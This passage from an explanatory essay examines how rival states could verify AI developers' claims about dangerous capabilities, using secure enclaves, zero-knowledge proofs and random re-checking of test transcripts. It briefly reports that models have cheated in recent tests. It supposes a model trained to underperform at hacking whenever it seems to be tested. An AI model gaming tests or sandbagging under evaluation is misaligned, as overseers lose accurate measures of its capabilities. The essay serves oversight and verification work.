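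The technical report gives no scores, so it shows that the procedure ran but not what it found. It also discloses several gaps. Each side is supposed to let the other inspect its code, and may black out only parts that use approved operations that can't send data out. Google could not rebuild Gemini's software to meet this rule in time, so some of its code was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the testers had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

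The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip maker work together. AVERI could accept that risk, but a rival government probably couldn't, because in this trial both were American, as was the developer. Chinese officials would have little reason to send secret hacking tasks to a Google data centre with Nvidia and Intel chips, and American officials would feel the same about sending a model to a Chinese data centre.

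Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This would make it harder for a rival to pass off a false result, but it would also make a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model and the questions. An open-weight model might be the sensible place to begin, because its parameters are already public and only the questions would need protecting.

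Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, think the method matters most for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, but cyber tests are harder to fit inside an enclave than the questions in the trial. A question about cyberattacks needs only a written answer, whereas a model solving one of the 200 tasks has to run tools against a simulated network, which would also have to be inside the enclave. Even without the network, the largest models need many chips working together, and the trial used one chip.

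Secrecy also conflicts with accuracy. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand. A rival that received the answers could train its own model on them, so a developer would want only "above" or "below" to leave the enclave. Nobody could then read the transcripts to find a misnamed file or a model that cheated, and both have happened in recent tests.

### Proofs that don't show their reasons

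A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. In a well-known example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls, one red and one green, are not identical, as he believes they are. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

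Proofs about AI models apply the same idea to arithmetic. The developer commits to the model's parameters and runs the test. It then expresses the calculation as a very long list of equations and commits to the numbers in them. The checker asks for random combinations of the equations, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. If the calculation passes, the checker knows that the committed model produced the score, without seeing any of its parameters. Unlike a secure enclave, this doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker.

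The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Proving one run took 388 seconds, though checking the proof took less than three. For the version with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if each token needs its own proof, plus another 23 days to prepare the commitments.

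The 200-task evaluation involves 2,000 attempts. Proving them all on one machine would take nine days at 388 seconds per attempt, or almost a century at 18 days per attempt. Much of the difference comes from whether each token is assumed to need a separate proof. The lower figure is too optimistic, because an agent runs a model many times in each attempt. Both figures are also for small, old models. If proving time rose in proportion to model size, nine days for a model with 7 billion parameters would become about three and a half years for one with a trillion.

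Researchers are reducing the time and computation that proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by the layers of the model so that many machines can work on it at once, which shortens the wait more than it reduces the total work. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) added up measurements of individual operations to estimate the resources needed to prove how a developer trained a model of up to 13 billion parameters. It also found that a developer can commit to a released model once and use the same commitment in every later audit, which suits a regular exchange.

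Google has already used a zero-knowledge proof to support a finding without revealing its dangerous details, though the finding was not about an AI model. In March 2026, its researchers announced that a future quantum computer would need fewer resources than expected to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they published a proof of the estimate instead of the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the attack.

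Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that a flaw in the proof's software let outsiders forge a better result than Google's until Google fixed it. Google's scientific claims were still correct, but members of an exchange would have to remember that the program that checks a proof can be flawed even when the mathematics is sound.

The secrecy didn't last either. Others reproduced the circuits and improved on them within two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Bischoff says in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that keeping the result secret backfired. The proof hid the method, but Google had also published how few resources an attack would need, which gave other researchers a target they knew was reachable. A proven score of 130 would likewise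 show a rival developer that such a score is reachable.

### Re-checking a sample

A company doesn't need to prove every entry it reports, just as inspectors of conventional forces never counted every tank. For each of the 200 tasks, the company could publish a separate code that commits it to its result and transcript. Once all the codes are public, the checkers pick some tasks at random, and the company reveals the results and transcripts for only those tasks.

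Suppose 10 per cent of the entries are false. One random check misses them with probability 0.9, and 22 checks all miss them with probability 0.9²², or about 0.10. So 22 checks find at least one false entry about 90 per cent of the time. The chance of finding one is slightly higher if the checkers never pick the same entry twice, as they wouldn't in practice.

The checks are more likely to catch a lie when the company has to falsify more entries. The threshold is "more than 100", so a company whose model solved 130 tasks would have to record 30 of them as failures to report "below". That is 15 per cent of the entries, and 22 checks would catch it about 97 per cent of the time. If the model solved 103, the company would need only three false entries, and the same checks would catch those less than a third of the time. The method is therefore good at exposing a dangerous model disguised as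 a weak one, but it would often miss a false report about a model just over the threshold. Those misses matter less, since a model that solves 103 tasks is hardly more dangerous than one that solves 100.

The sample of tasks should be random, with neither side choosing it. Each side can commit to a random number and then reveal it, and a computer can use the sum of the two numbers to draw the tasks. A company that knew which tasks would come up could report truthfully on only those, while a rival that chose the tasks could ask for the transcripts it most wanted to read.

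Opening an entry is risky because the transcript may contain a working attack. The checkers could read it in a closed room or have an enclave check it. Each opened task also becomes less useful for future tests. If the checkers opened 22 new tasks every month, they would have opened all 200 within ten months.

Rerunning a task is not a reliable check either, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, as often happened in the institutes' third joint exercise. If the model fails a task that was reported as solved, that does not prove anyone lied. Checkers would have to examine the original records or allow for a certain number of mismatches.

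Sampling can also make the mathematical proofs faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a scheme in which the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, and the checker asks to see those along a randomly chosen path through the model. Committing took under six milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for the full proof. The scheme is faster because it gives weaker guarantees. The checker also sees some of the model's parameters, so a developer would have to limit how many paths a rival could open.

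### Three approaches in a paper from both countries

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the US and China could check each other's promises about AI. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "The model with this hash solved no more than 100 of the 200 tasks" is such a claim, unlike "Our models are safe."

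They discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treat them as complementary. The names suggest a division by where the evidence comes from, and the tools in the wider literature fit it fairly well:

- **Oversight-based** checks would rely on people, such as auditors who read a developer's records and employees who report wrongdoing. They can pick up things that no calculation covers, including rumours of a stronger model down the corridor. They also bring outsiders close to a company's secrets.
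- **Proof-based** checks would rely on mathematics, as commitments and zero-knowledge proofs do. They expose the least, but they apply only to a calculation that the developer has declared.
- **Infrastructure-based** checks would rely on chips and data centres, for example through secure enclaves or devices that monitor how a group of chips is being used. They could show how much computing a developer does, provided that both sides trust the equipment.

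No single approach covers all seven fields of the specimen report. A commitment could lock in the score, an enclave could run the test, and an auditor could ask the staff whether they had spent 400 hours on it.

Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Other studies differ mainly in emphasis. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment in new equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, and warns that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

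The trials suggest that two governments could use commitments now. They could test a small model in an enclave within months if they agreed on whose chips to use. Full zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models are not yet feasible.

### What the proofs leave open

Even if the company commits to its model, the test runs in hardware that both sides trust, and the checkers find no false entries, members learn only whether one particular model solved more than 100 tasks. They may still be wrong about how dangerous the company's models are.

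The company might have submitted last year's model and withheld a better one. A hash identifies the model that was tested, but it can't show how that model compares with the others on the company's servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips that could prove a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training. That would make it much harder to submit a weak substitute, but only for models trained on chips with such devices. A simpler check is to wait for the company's next release. If the company reports "below" in October and releases a model in November that solves 180 tasks when others test it, the company will have to explain the discrepancy.

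Proofs don't help with elicitation either. The first-pass score of 70 in the 200-task evaluation was genuine, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm it as readily as the later score of 130. Secret questions prevent a developer from training its model to fail those particular tasks, but the developer could still train it to be bad at hacking in general whenever it seems to be being tested.

Secure hardware offers one way to rely less on the developer's effort. The rival could send its own best prompts and tools into the enclave, encrypted like the tasks, and try to get a higher score without revealing its techniques. This may be the most valuable use of an enclave for two rivals. But testers improve their prompts by reading what the model did, and the developer would want to keep those transcripts inside the enclave. If the rival sees only "below" after each attempt, it has very little to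 learn from.

The claim that no other model exists is the hardest to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that such negative claims carry a heavier burden of proof. A commitment covers only what a developer chooses to declare, just as inspections of declared barracks could not find tanks in an undeclared depot. States would have to account for all the large data centres that might hold or train another model. Amodo recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

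Even a complete account of the data centres would miss some changes. In the specimen, better elicitation alone took the model past the threshold. A developer could therefore take a model it had honestly declared "below" and bring it "above" without adding any chips that others might notice.
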